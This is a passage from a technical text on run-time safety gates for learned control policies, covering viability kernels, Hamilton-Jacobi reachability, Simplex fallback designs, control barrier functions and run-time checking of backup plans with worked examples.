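In a finite system, every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the algorithm must stop. With infinitely many states it may go on forever. This happens with Al-Eryani's network cell when the fallback has half the required strength, so that x⁺ = 1.08x + u with |u| ≤ 0.04 and only loads up to 0.5 are recoverable. If a round begins with the bound |x| ≤ L, it ends with the bound

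(L + 0.04)/1.08

The bounds are 1, 0.963, 0.929 and so on. After 50 rounds the bound is 0.511. It never reaches 0.5, so every set in the sequence contains some unrecoverable states.

The designer can also work outwards from a terminal set. The computation starts with the single state x = 0, which the fallback can hold by doing nothing, and each round adds every allowed state from which some action leads into the current set. The same formula now gives 0, 0.037, 0.071 and so on, reaching 0.489 after 50 rounds. Each of these sets is control-invariant, because every state in it has an action that leads to the smaller set before it. The designer can therefore stop after any round and have a sound gate.

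The first sequence consists of *outer approximations*, which contain the whole viability kernel and some states beyond it. A gate built on one is unsound, because it can admit a state from which failure is inevitable. The second consists of *inner approximations*, which lie within the kernel. A gate built on one of these is sound but restrictive. A designer can still compare an outer approximation with an inner one to see how much the inner one could grow. Here, the gap between 0.489 and 0.511 hardly justifies another 50 rounds.

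But not every subset of the kernel makes a sound gate. If the whole-number car's table omitted every state with speed 3, a car at speed 4 couldn't slow down without leaving the set, and it couldn't coast for long either. An inner approximation must therefore either be control-invariant itself or come with a fallback known to work from every state in it.

No algorithm can compute the kernel of every system with infinitely many states. A computer program with unlimited memory is one such system. Its state is the contents of its memory, and its only action is to run the next instruction. If every state is allowed unless the program has halted, the starting state is recoverable exactly when the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Simple dynamics don't avoid the problem, because two counters that a program can raise, lower and test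 for zero are enough to simulate any computation. Designers can still solve particular systems, such as the car, and can often find an inner approximation when they can't compute the exact kernel.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to delete from. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let g(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, that is negative exactly when state x breaks a constraint. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from x onward if the controller acts to keep the margin large and the disturbance acts to make it small. A state is recoverable if V(x) is at least zero.

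*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation for discrete time without disturbances:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(F(x, u)) }

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest still to come. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from V = g, solves the equation. This is a numerical version of the deletion algorithm, since the states whose value is still at least zero after n rounds are those in Kₙ. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) allows for disturbances by taking the worst case over w for each action before choosing the best action.

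In continuous time the recursion becomes a differential equation. Let τ be the time remaining and f(x, u, w) the rate at which the state changes. In the form used by Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, the equation is

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0

with V = g when τ = 0, and

H(x, p) = max over u of min over w of p · f(x, u, w)

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can make V rise against the worst disturbance. For a car approaching the wall at speed v with less than v seconds left, the solution is V = d − vτ + τ²/2. At 3 metres and 3 metres per second with one second left, V is 0.5, the half metre that remained when the short mission ended. Once τ reaches v, the car has had time to stop, and V settles at d − v²/2, which is −1.5 for the same car. The gradient of d − v²/2 is (1, −v) and the state changes at the rate (−v, a), so the controller maximises −v −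 va. Full braking, a = −1, gives the maximum, so H is zero and V stays constant as τ increases further.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this settled value function to mark out the recoverable states.

Classical solvers store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 points. A system with six dimensions needs 10¹² points, or about four terabytes for a single copy of V at four bytes a point, and the solver must update every point many times. A quadrotor with 13 dimensions would need 10²⁶ points. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more dimension. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* describes grids as accurate for systems with typically fewer than six dimensions, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023)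 calls them practically intractable beyond five. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) computed the kernel for a model with four dimensions and used it as a benchmark for gates that do not use the kernel.

A problem can be easier than its number of dimensions suggests. In one of Givens and colleagues' test problems, one aircraft chases another, and it takes six numbers to describe their positions and headings. Whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three numbers, so a three-dimensional grid with 81 points per dimension was enough to solve the six-dimensional problem. Exact methods can also handle larger systems if the dynamics split into self-contained parts.

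A grid solution needs an error bound to serve as a proof, because without one the computed set could include states outside the kernel. V often has kinks where it is not differentiable, and *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that these cause numerical inaccuracies even in high-order schemes.

### Polyhedra and polynomials

Two families of methods do without a grid. If the dynamics are linear and the constraints are linear inequalities, the set that remains after each round of deletion is a *polyhedron*, a region with flat faces. Each round finds every state x from which some action u leads into the current polyhedron, by eliminating u from the inequalities. The network cell is the one-dimensional case, where two inequalities always suffice. With more dimensions, elimination takes much more computation, because removing one variable can turn m inequalities into as many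 as m²/4. Software can discard redundant inequalities, but the number of faces may still grow from one round to the next. The rounds may also continue forever, as they do for the cell. In that case every polyhedron computed is an outer approximation, unless the designer works outwards from a terminal set.

*Sum-of-squares* methods apply when the dynamics are polynomial. They search for a polynomial p, a kind of barrier function, such that the states with p(x) ≥ 0 are all allowed and form a control-invariant set. Both requirements amount to certain other polynomials never being negative, which is NP-hard to check even at degree four. The methods therefore require each of these polynomials to be a sum of squares, which is a stronger condition but easier to check. Convex optimisation can search for such sums.

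If the search succeeds, it gives an inner approximation with a proof. If it fails, the designer learns little, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The search is harder when the controller is also unknown, because multiplying p by the controller then makes the problem non-convex. The optimisation also grows with the number of variables. For polynomials of degree eight, it involves matrices with 210 rows for six variables, 2,380 for 13 and 316,251 for 50. This growth is much slower than a grid's, but it still rules out large systems unless they have structure the designer can exploit.

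### Learned value functions

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. At sampled states and times, they adjusted the network's weights to bring the left-hand side of the equation closer to zero, so they didn't have to supply the correct values. The computing resources needed depend on the complexity of the set's shape and not directly on the number of dimensions. They demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one in which vehicles negotiate a narrow passage.

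*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves, under technical assumptions, that the network's estimate approaches the true V everywhere as the training error goes to zero. In practice the error never reaches zero. Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network may easily overestimate V, which can make an unrecoverable state look safe. In Givens and colleagues' six-number version of the aircraft chase, DeepReach overestimated V in just over half the states and classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

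Their method, ConDR, is meant to reject some safe states rather than accept unsafe ones. It trains the network to keep ∂V/∂τ − H at or below −ε, for a small margin ε, instead of at or below zero. They prove that the exact solution of this altered equation never exceeds the true V and falls short by at most ετ. The trained network only approximates that solution, but in the six-number problem it classified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe. In exchange, it wrongly rejected 0.65% of the safe states, about twice as many as DeepReach.

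If training penalizes only overestimates, a network can avoid the penalty by classifying every state as unsafe. This happened when Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training that prevents it. In the three-number version of the chase, the gate then constantly overrode the controller with evasive actions derived from a useless value function. About 35% of simulated runs ended in a collision, compared with 18% without any gate. An empty safe set is technically an inner approximation of the kernel, but it gives no assurance that the fallback works.

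Even the full version of ConDR did not produce a sound gate. In the six-number problem, Givens and colleagues used a pursuer that followed a learned worst-case strategy and began runs only from states they had verified as safe, so a sound gate would have prevented every collision. Collisions occurred in 16% of runs without a gate, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. These rates are much higher than 0.06% because that figure is an average over all unsafe states, while the gate intervenes only when the system reaches the boundary of the learned set, where a small error in V or in the evasive action can cause a collision.

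The error can be bounded after training. For a network built like ConDR's, if ∂V/∂τ − H is at most δ everywhere, the learned V exceeds the true one by at most δT over a time horizon T. The gate's threshold can then be set at δT instead of zero. However, it is hard to verify that the condition holds everywhere. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 pairs of states and times to find a δ that holds for 99% of such pairs with 99.9% confidence, and they say this is not a formal certificate. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, had earlier computed an error bound for DeepReach and used it to obtain sets that are safe with high probability, for landing a rocket and for keeping several vehicles apart.

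The largest recent results are of this statistical kind or weaker. Feng and colleagues trained value functions for a network model with 80 dimensions. Its dynamics split into parts, so they could compare the result with the true answer, and their method wrongly classified about 2.1% of the failing states as succeeding. In a harder test, a quadrotor with 13 dimensions had to fly through an opening in a wall. They could certify a region covering 3.65% of the state space, while two earlier learning methods yielded no certified region. The region is small partly because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. Their own controller succeeded from only 4.8% of the random starting states.

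"Certified" here means that, with near certainty, at most 1% of the states in the region lead to failure. This is weaker than soundness, because a policy could steer the system into those failing states. The policy wouldn't have to be malicious, since one optimized for speed may benefit from visiting unusual states.

Feng and colleagues also trained a racing car's value function, which took an overhead image of more than 16,000 pixels as input. In 50 simulated trials on familiar and new tracks, the gated car never crashed, while the same controller without the gate crashed in about half. A small physical car then completed ten laps without a collision. This is the most impressive demonstration of scale, but the evidence comes from test drives, and no region was certified.

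Stricter guarantees exist for learned functions. Yang (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, obtained formally verified value functions for all nine tasks in a benchmark of common control problems. *Certified Approximate Reachability* derives a proven error bound ε for a learned function. The gate then uses an inner approximation of the recoverable set if it accepts only states with values above ε, and an outer approximation if it accepts all states with values above −ε. Both methods require designers to verify a neural network, which the gate was meant to avoid, but this network is separate from the policy, so the proof remains valid when the policy is retrained.

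A time limit can also weaken these guarantees. Givens and colleagues used a horizon of one time unit in all their tests. Unless V has settled by then, even a perfect solution may label some unrecoverable states as safe.

### Settling for a smaller set

Nearly all of this computation goes into finding the largest control-invariant set. A smaller set that contains the starting state is enough for the third premise, and it may be far easier to find and prove invariant.

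The set can also grow after the system starts running. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a gate for a policy that is still learning. Each update uses one batch of data to enlarge the set and a separate batch to certify it with a probabilistic guarantee. This moves much of the computation out of the offline phase, but the method assumes an initial set for the gate to use before the first update.

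## Proving one fallback controller in advance

A designer who accepts a smaller set than the viability kernel can begin with the fallback controller and let it determine the set. Call the fallback κ, so that κ(x) is the action it applies in state x. The designer proves a recovery region for κ, and the gate admits only states in that region. The claim to prove is then about a system that follows

x⁺ = F(x, κ(x), w)

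This claim has the same form as the one about the learned policy, with κ in place of π, but it is easier to prove because the designer chooses κ. A proof about a network with millions of weights may be infeasible, while the proof for a fallback that brakes at half strength takes one line of algebra. The car then needs v² metres to stop, so every approaching car with v² ≤ d is in the recovery region. A gate built on that region is sound and doesn't require computing the kernel, though it is more restrictive than necessary.

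### The original Simplex design

Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a plant keeps running, and applied it to a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors. The new software may contain faults, so a simpler, trusted controller stands by to take over.

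The gate needs a rule for when to switch. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, summarise the original one, which applies to linear systems without disturbances:

ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, A and B are matrices of constants, and the control input u has limits. The designer computes a fallback law u = Kx and an ellipsoid, the set of states where xᵀPx ≤ 1. The unverified controller runs the plant while the state is well inside the ellipsoid. When the state is about to leave, the fallback takes over.

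The expression xᵀPx is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. It serves as a *Lyapunov function* V(x), meaning it is positive away from the resting point and falls along every path the fallback produces. Because V falls, a state that starts in the ellipsoid, where V is at most 1, cannot leave it. If the ellipsoid also lies inside the allowed set, it is part of the fallback's recovery region.

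V falls under the fallback if the matrix

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)

is negative definite, which means that placing it between xᵀ and x gives a negative number for every x except zero. K and P are both unknown and multiply each other, which makes a direct search hard. The designer therefore replaces them with Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, and the condition becomes

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0

where ≺ 0 stands for negative definite. No unknown now multiplies another. This is a *linear matrix inequality*, and convex optimisation can solve such inequalities efficiently. A state constraint |aᵀx| ≤ 1 turns into aᵀQa ≤ 1, the limits on u take a similar form, and the solver looks for the Q that gives the largest ellipsoid. For a system with 13 state variables, such as the quadrotor that would need a grid of 10²⁶ points, Q contains only 91 separate numbers.

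*Verified Switched Control System Design* (2014) describes the same method for linearised systems. The proof covers only the linear model, so a designer who wants a guarantee for the nonlinear system must also bound the difference between the two.

### An ellipse inside a square

Hobbs and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, the action u is an acceleration between −1 and 1, and

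ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u

The allowed set is the square in which both x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, as if the car had a wall on either side and a speed limit. The fallback u = −x₁ − x₂ behaves like a spring and a damper that draw the car to the centre. The Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the centre. The ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square and has an area of π/√1.31, or about 2.74. It covers 69% of the allowed states.

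The viability kernel covers 92% of the square. A car moving right at speed x₂ needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop, so it is recoverable only if its distance from the right edge, 1 − x₁, is at least that much. This condition and its mirror image on the left each remove an area of 1/6 from the square's total area of 4.

The calculation for the ellipse contains a gap, however. Hobbs and colleagues state that the fallback's output stays within the limits throughout the square, but at the corner (1, 1) the formula gives −2. Even on the ellipse it reaches about 1.27 in size. The car cannot accelerate that hard, so the rate above is wrong wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. There the car gets u = −1, and V changes at the rate

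−0.2x₁² − 2x₂² + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is positive in this part of the ellipse, so the limit weakens the pull towards the centre. The whole expression still stays at or below about −0.18 there, and by symmetry the same holds on the opposite side. V therefore decreases under the limited input too, and the ellipse is a valid recovery region.

A designer could avoid this check by shrinking the ellipse to V ≤ 0.62, where the formula never gives more than 1, but the ellipse then covers only 43% of the square. The ellipse can instead grow to V ≤ 1.09 before it touches the edge of the square, and V still falls under the limited input. *Safe control design for uncertain linear systems under input saturation* (Lacerda and Silva) builds the limit into the design conditions, so the search can use controllers that sometimes reach it.

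Changing the fallback helps more. With u = −x₁ − 0.1x₂, the function x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −0.2x₂², so it never rises. The controller's output stays within the limits on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.99, which covers 78% of the square. No ellipse inside the square can cover more than 79%, so most of the remaining gap between this disc and the kernel comes from requiring the region to be an ellipse.

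| Region that the gate admits | Fallback | Share of the allowed square |
|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel | braking as hard as necessary | 92% |
| x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.99 | −x₁ − 0.1x₂ | 78% |
| V ≤ 1.09 | −x₁ − x₂, limited to ±1 | 75% |
| V ≤ 1 | −x₁ − x₂, limited to ±1 | 69% |
| V ≤ 0.62 | −x₁ − x₂, never at its limit | 43% |

The loss can be much greater in other systems. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* reports that adding a run-time calculation to the offline one enlarged the usable region by 227% for an inverted pendulum with limited input. The region from the offline calculation alone was therefore less than a third as large.

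### What the designer has to prove

The original Simplex rule checks only the state, not the proposed action, so it needs a margin. Suppose the gate in the disc example checks the state ten times a second. The worst possible action can increase the state's distance from the centre by 1.3 per second, or 0.13 between checks. The gate must therefore switch to the fallback when the distance exceeds about 0.87, so the learned policy can use only 59% of the square.

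A gate that sees the action can work without a margin for the policy's worst behaviour. The region-based filter in Hobbs and colleagues, for example, predicts the next state and passes the action if that state is in the region. The designer must still make sure that the system does not leave the allowed set between two checks.

Desai and colleagues (2019) set out the obligations for a state-based gate in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots. They use two regions, a "safe" one and a smaller "safer" one inside it. With checks every Δ seconds, the design is *well-formed* if it meets these conditions:

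- Both controllers command the same outputs, and each issues commands at least once every Δ seconds.
- Under the fallback, the system never leaves the safe region.
- From every state in the safe region, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer region and keeps it there for at least Δ seconds.
- From every state in the safer region, no sequence of actions can take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ seconds.

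Their "safe region" must be a recovery region or part of one, because a region whose states merely satisfy the constraints would fail the condition on the fallback. The 2Δ allows one period until the next check and another for the switch to take effect. The first condition requires the learned policy to issue its commands on time, but no condition restricts which actions it chooses, because the last condition covers every possible sequence of actions.

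The policy can regain control only if the fallback returns the state to the safer region, although safety doesn't require this return. With the fallback u = −x₁, the state circles the centre at a constant distance. The disc is invariant, so the gate would be sound, but once the fallback took over near the edge, the policy would never regain control. The damped version, u = −x₁ − 0.1x₂, brings the state back to the safer region. With Δ = 0.1, that region has a radius of about 0.74, and the state takes about six seconds to reach it from the edge.

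Six seconds may be too long to correct a dangerous course. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for this correction. Proving that V falls does not guarantee how fast it falls unless the designer requires a minimum rate.

The proof must also cover the fallback as engineers implement it. The calculations above assume that the fallback adjusts its output continuously. If it updates u = −x₁ only ten times a second and holds the value in between, the circle becomes an outward spiral that grows by about 0.25% with each update. The damping makes the spiral turn inward, but the first step from the disc's rightmost point still ends very slightly outside the disc. The designer would have to prove a slightly different region for the implemented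 controller.

Simple fallbacks make such details manageable. The F-16's collision-avoidance system has only one manoeuvre, its roll and 5g pull-up, while a related system that avoids other aircraft has nine. A gate with several fallbacks for the same constraints can admit every state in the union of their recovery regions, because at least one fallback works from each of those states.

Fallbacks for different constraints combine less well. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One fallback climbs and the other turns back, and a gate that deals with the ground first may let the aircraft cross the boundary. Even if each fallback is proved correct for its own constraint, from some states neither satisfies both. The designer then needs a fallback proved to satisfy both constraints together.

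The F-16 designers also had to consider harm from the recovery manoeuvre. Their requirements put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, and forbid the manoeuvre during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. If the allowed set leaves out a constraint like this, the recovery region can contain states in which the fallback causes an accident.

### Control barrier functions

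A Simplex gate switches abruptly between two controllers. This can wear out actuators, and passengers would dislike a car that intervenes only by braking fully. A *control barrier function* lets the gate adjust an action only as much as necessary.

Let h be a function of the state, and let C be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. C must lie inside the allowed set. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and the gate applies u. Then h is a control barrier function on C if, for some constant k > 0, every state in C has an available action with

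ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k h(x)

(Definitions often allow a more general function of h on the right.) The safety margin h may shrink, but only at a rate that slows as h approaches zero. If the gate enforces this inequality at every moment, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e⁻ᵏᵗ, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the gate picks the one closest to the proposed action.

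For a car approaching the wall, h = d − v²/2 works. Its rate of change is −v − va, and full braking makes this zero, so a suitable action always exists. With k = 1, the inequality says

a ≤ h/v − 1

At 12 metres and 4 metres per second, h is 4 and the largest permitted acceleration is 0, so a proposal of full throttle becomes coasting. At 9 metres and the same speed, h is 1 and the car must brake at 0.75 or more.

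It is tempting to use the distance to the obstacle itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration at all. The inequality becomes v ≤ kd, and in a state where that is false, no action can make it true at once. Designers often respond by treating v ≤ kd as the constraint and using the function

h = kd − v

This one changes at the rate −kv − a, so the gate can influence it. With unlimited brakes, it would be a valid barrier function. With k = 1, however, a car 4 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second has h = 0 and must brake at 4 metres per second squared to keep h from becoming negative. The car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to stop and will hit the wall, even though h has not yet been negative.

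The function fails because it accounts for the wall's position but not the brakes' limits. Full braking satisfies the inequality only up to a speed of 1/k. For a top speed of 10 metres per second, k = 0.1 makes the function valid, but the gate then requires 40 metres of clearance at 4 metres per second, five times the stopping distance. Hobbs and colleagues separately require that, from every state in the set, some input within the limits satisfies all of the gate's constraints. Otherwise, the gate's optimisation may lack a solution just when the car needs one.

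A *barrier certificate* is the corresponding function for one fixed controller. The inequality has to hold for the action that this controller applies, so finding a certificate proves that the fallback works, not just that some safe action exists. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses barrier certificates to prove the fallback safe and automatically derives the switching rule from them. Hobbs and colleagues recall *Nagumo's theorem*, which means that only the edge of C, where h = 0, has to be checked. Under mild technical conditions, C is invariant under a controller exactly when h is not falling at any state on that edge.

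### Verifying a neural barrier function

Designers seldom have a formula like d − v²/2. They can train a neural network to serve as h, but training checks the inequality only at sampled states, and a proof must cover every state. Exact verification is possible because many networks are piecewise linear. A *ReLU* neuron outputs r(z) = max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. The whole network is linear over any set of states where the same neurons are on.

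A network with four such neurons can guard the car up to a speed of 4:

h = d − r(v) − r(v − 1) − r(v − 2) − r(v − 3)

Between speeds of 0 and 1, the clearance the network requires rises by 1 metre for each extra metre per second. This slope is 2 between speeds of 1 and 2, 3 between 2 and 3, and 4 between 3 and 4. On the edge of the set, full braking changes h at a rate equal to the slope minus v. The worst case within each piece is the highest speed, where the rate is zero. Checking that speed in each of the four pieces therefore proves the condition for every state on the edge. At a speed of 4, the network requires 10 metres of clearance, while the kernel requires 8.

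If we halve the weight on r(v), the network fits the kernel much more closely. The distance it requires is exactly v²/2 at every whole-number speed and never more than an eighth of a metre above that at other speeds. But it fails verification because, at a speed just below 1, the slope is 0.5, so h falls at almost 0.5 per second even under full braking. Every state in its set is recoverable, and a gate that switched to full braking would be sound, but a gate that had to keep h above zero would find no available action. A low training error therefore doesn't guarantee that the inequality holds, and a network with a larger error can pass.

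For larger networks, the verifier has to examine every piece that the edge h = 0 crosses. If the dynamics are also linear, checking each piece takes a linear program, which is a routine optimisation problem, plus a check at the creases where pieces meet. The difficulty is the number of pieces. One layer of 100 neurons can divide a two-dimensional state space into up to 5,051 pieces, and a six-dimensional one into up to about 1.3 billion. The edge crosses only some of these, and a verifier can often discard many at once.

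Another approach gives each neuron a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, and uses mixed-integer programming to search for a state that breaks the inequality. If the solver finds one, the designer adds it to the training data and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the network passes. Nonlinear dynamics require additional proven bounds, which slow each check and may cause the verifier to reject a valid network. Yang's formally verified value functions for nine benchmark tasks show that proofs of this general kind are feasible for standard control problems. The worst-case computation time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons that the verifier cannot determine to be on or off in advance.

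### When the fallback is also learned

The fallbacks so far have been simple enough to prove, but nobody can write down a simple law that keeps a four-legged robot upright while an opponent runs at it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a fallback instead. In their game, two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to reach the other's end. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The control problem has 62 observed quantities and 12 action dimensions, far too many to cover with a grid.

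They first trained a fallback against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, together with a network that estimates how safe each action is. They then trained the game-playing policy with the fallback and network gating its actions, and kept the same gate at deployment. In simulation, the resulting robots had the highest win rates in a comparison with eight other methods for safe learning. The approach also worked against a human opponent on real hardware.

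Even without a proof, separating the fallback from the task is useful because the fallback has only one objective and developers can retrain the playing policy without changing the fallback. Wu and colleagues prove that under ideal gates, policies in equilibrium in the gated game remain in equilibrium when both players can choose any safe policy. But an ideal gate uses the largest control-invariant set, which their trained gate only approximates. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a recovery region for the fallback they trained, and their win rates can't establish one either.

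If κ is a network, an offline proof about it would bring back much of the difficulty that a simple κ avoids. The proof may still be easier than one about the policy, because κ can be smaller and designers can train it with verification in mind.

However the fallback was obtained, it passes on only the property that somebody has proved about it. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a learned policy with a fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. At each step, their wrapper chooses between the two using the policy's own estimate of how well things are going and a random draw. They prove that the combined system also reaches the goal. However, they state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations, so a car with a fallback that provably brings it to its parking space could still hit a wall on the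 way.

A designer can put a simple, proven fallback behind a learned one instead of proving the learned one, but the gate must then keep the learned fallback inside the simple one's recovery region, as it would any other unverified controller. The learned fallback may recover more smoothly or get back to work sooner, but it doesn't enlarge the set of states that the gate can admit. To use the states that only the learned fallback can recover from, the gate needs some other evidence that it will succeed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a school of thought that requires no prior proof of the backup controller and relies on simulating it at run time instead.

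## Finding and checking a backup plan at run time

A gate can test whether a proposed action leads to a state inside the recovery region by running the fallback forward in the model from that state. This test doesn't require knowing the region's boundary. The gate still keeps the system in a control-invariant set, but designers don't have to compute that set in advance, contrary to the third premise.

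### One simulated path at a time

Let A be the allowed set, κ the fallback, and C a terminal set inside A that the system never leaves while κ is in control. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the system reaches after t steps of κ from state x. For a horizon of T steps, let S(T) be the set of states x that pass this test:

φ(t, x) is in A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in C

Hobbs and colleagues call S(T) the *safe backward image* of C. S(T) is control-invariant. Suppose x passes the test and κ acts for one step. From the new state, κ keeps the system in A for the remaining T − 1 steps, which end in C. One more step of κ keeps the system in C, so the new state also passes the test. For the same reason, a state that passes with horizon T also passes with T + 1, so lengthening the horizon never removes states from the set. With T = 0, the set is C.

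To check whether a state is in S(T), the gate applies the model at most T times. A simulated path of 100 steps has 100 points regardless of the state's dimension, while a grid for the 13-dimensional quadrotor has 10²⁶ points.

The car is again 12 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second. Full throttle would take it to 7.5 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second. Simulated braking from there takes it to 3 metres at 4 metres per second, then half a metre past the wall, so the gate rejects full throttle. Coasting would take it to 8 metres at 4 metres per second. Simulated braking then takes it to 4.5 metres, 2 metres and then half a metre, and it stops at the wall, so the gate accepts coasting. The formula v²/2 ≤ d gave the same results, but this gate doesn't need it. If the road turns icy, engineers can change one number in the model instead of recomputing a stored region.

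A computer can check only a finite number of points on a path, so the system might leave the allowed set between two of them. A car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, far enough for its planned path to cross a lamp post between two checked points. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled checks sufficient for most practical purposes, but not strictly a proof. Designers can close this gap by requiring some clearance at each checked point. If the car never exceeds speed v and the points are Δ seconds apart, it is always within vΔ/2 metres of the nearest one, so a clearance of that size, 1 metre in this case, rules out a collision between them.

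### Keeping the last plan that passed

The backup plan can come from an optimiser, a neural network or a random search instead of a fixed fallback, provided that the gate checks each plan before relying on it and keeps the last one that passed.

Suppose the gate has a plan that is valid from the current state x, meaning that the actions a₁, …, aₙ keep the system in A and bring it into C, where a known rule can hold it. The policy now proposes u, and a planner suggests a plan starting from F(x, u), the state u would lead to.

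- If the new plan passes the check, the gate applies u and stores the new plan. That plan is valid from the state in which the system now finds itself.
- If the new plan fails, or the check takes too long, the gate applies a₁. The system moves one step along the old plan's path, and a₂, …, aₙ are valid from there. The gate adds one action from the rule that holds the system in C, so the plan never runs out.

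Either way, the gate has a valid plan at the next step. By induction, if it has a valid plan at the start, it always has one, and the system never leaves A. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the policy or the planner. With disturbances, the induction is the same, except that a plan is valid only if it works for every disturbance within bounds, so the gate has to track a spreading set of states instead of a single path.

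*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* uses this scheme with a random search. The gate draws many action sequences that end in C and passes the proposal if at least one is safe. If none is safe, it follows the old plan, perhaps unnecessarily. If more than 5% of possible draws are safe, the probability that 100 independent draws all fail is below 0.6%, which bounds the chance of an unnecessary override. But the gate may still miss a safe manoeuvre that the search rarely draws.

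### A larger terminal set or a longer prediction

Designers can enlarge the set of admitted states by proving a larger terminal set before deployment, or by simulating further ahead at run time. The mobile-network cell with half the required fallback strength shows the exchange rate. Its load follows x⁺ = 1.08x + u with |u| ≤ 0.04, and loads up to 0.5 are recoverable. If the terminal set contains loads up to r, a plan of n steps can reach it from loads up to

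0.5 − (0.5 − r)/1.08ⁿ

Suppose the gate should admit loads up to 0.44.

| Terminal set proved offline | Steps to predict online | Growth of a measurement error along the plan |
|---|---|---|
| load exactly 0 | 28 | 8.6 times |
| loads up to 0.25 | 19 | 4.3 times |
| loads up to 0.4 | 7 | 1.7 times |
| loads up to 0.44 | 0 | none |

Each step of prediction replaces one round of the offline computation that works outwards from the terminal set. This saves little work for the cell, because a round is one line of arithmetic. In a large system, an offline round has to cover every state near the edge of the set, while an online step extends a single path.

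The last column assumes that the plan is a fixed list of pushes. An error of 0.01 in the measured load grows to 0.086 after 28 steps but only 0.017 after seven. This error growth is the main drawback of long predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that noise can make them less accurate. They treat a gate with a precomputed region as the special case of a plan of length zero. As systems become more complex, designers must rely more on prediction because they can no longer find large terminal sets.

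Engineers can often use their knowledge of the machine to choose a small terminal set, such as the states in which a car is parked, an aircraft circles at constant height or a spacecraft coasts in a safe orbit. Many of these sets have no thickness, so even a tiny deviation takes the system outside them. A car moving at a millimetre per second isn't parked, and a slight gust pushes an aircraft off its exact circle. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend showing that a controller brings the system back to such a set, or finding a larger invariant region around it.

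### The black-box simplex architecture

The gate that Mehmood and colleagues designed for two unverified controllers relies on this induction. Unlike a classical Simplex fallback, its planner, which they call a look-ahead baseline controller, can be wrong. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The policy proposes a command for the current state.
2. The planner returns a sequence of commands that begins with the proposal.
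3. The gate checks whether this sequence is permanently safe. If so, it stores the new sequence in place of the old one.
4. The gate sends the first command of the stored sequence to the system and deletes it from the store. If only one command is left, the gate keeps it and repeats it at every later step.
5. The system moves to its next state, and the cycle begins again.

Their safety theorem follows from the induction above, with repeating the last command as the rule that keeps the system in C.

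Their second theorem, on *transparency*, is that the policy keeps control throughout if a safe sequence always exists, the planner finds it and the gate accepts it. The proof is that, at each step, the planner returns a safe sequence that begins with the policy's command, and the gate stores the sequence and sends that command first.

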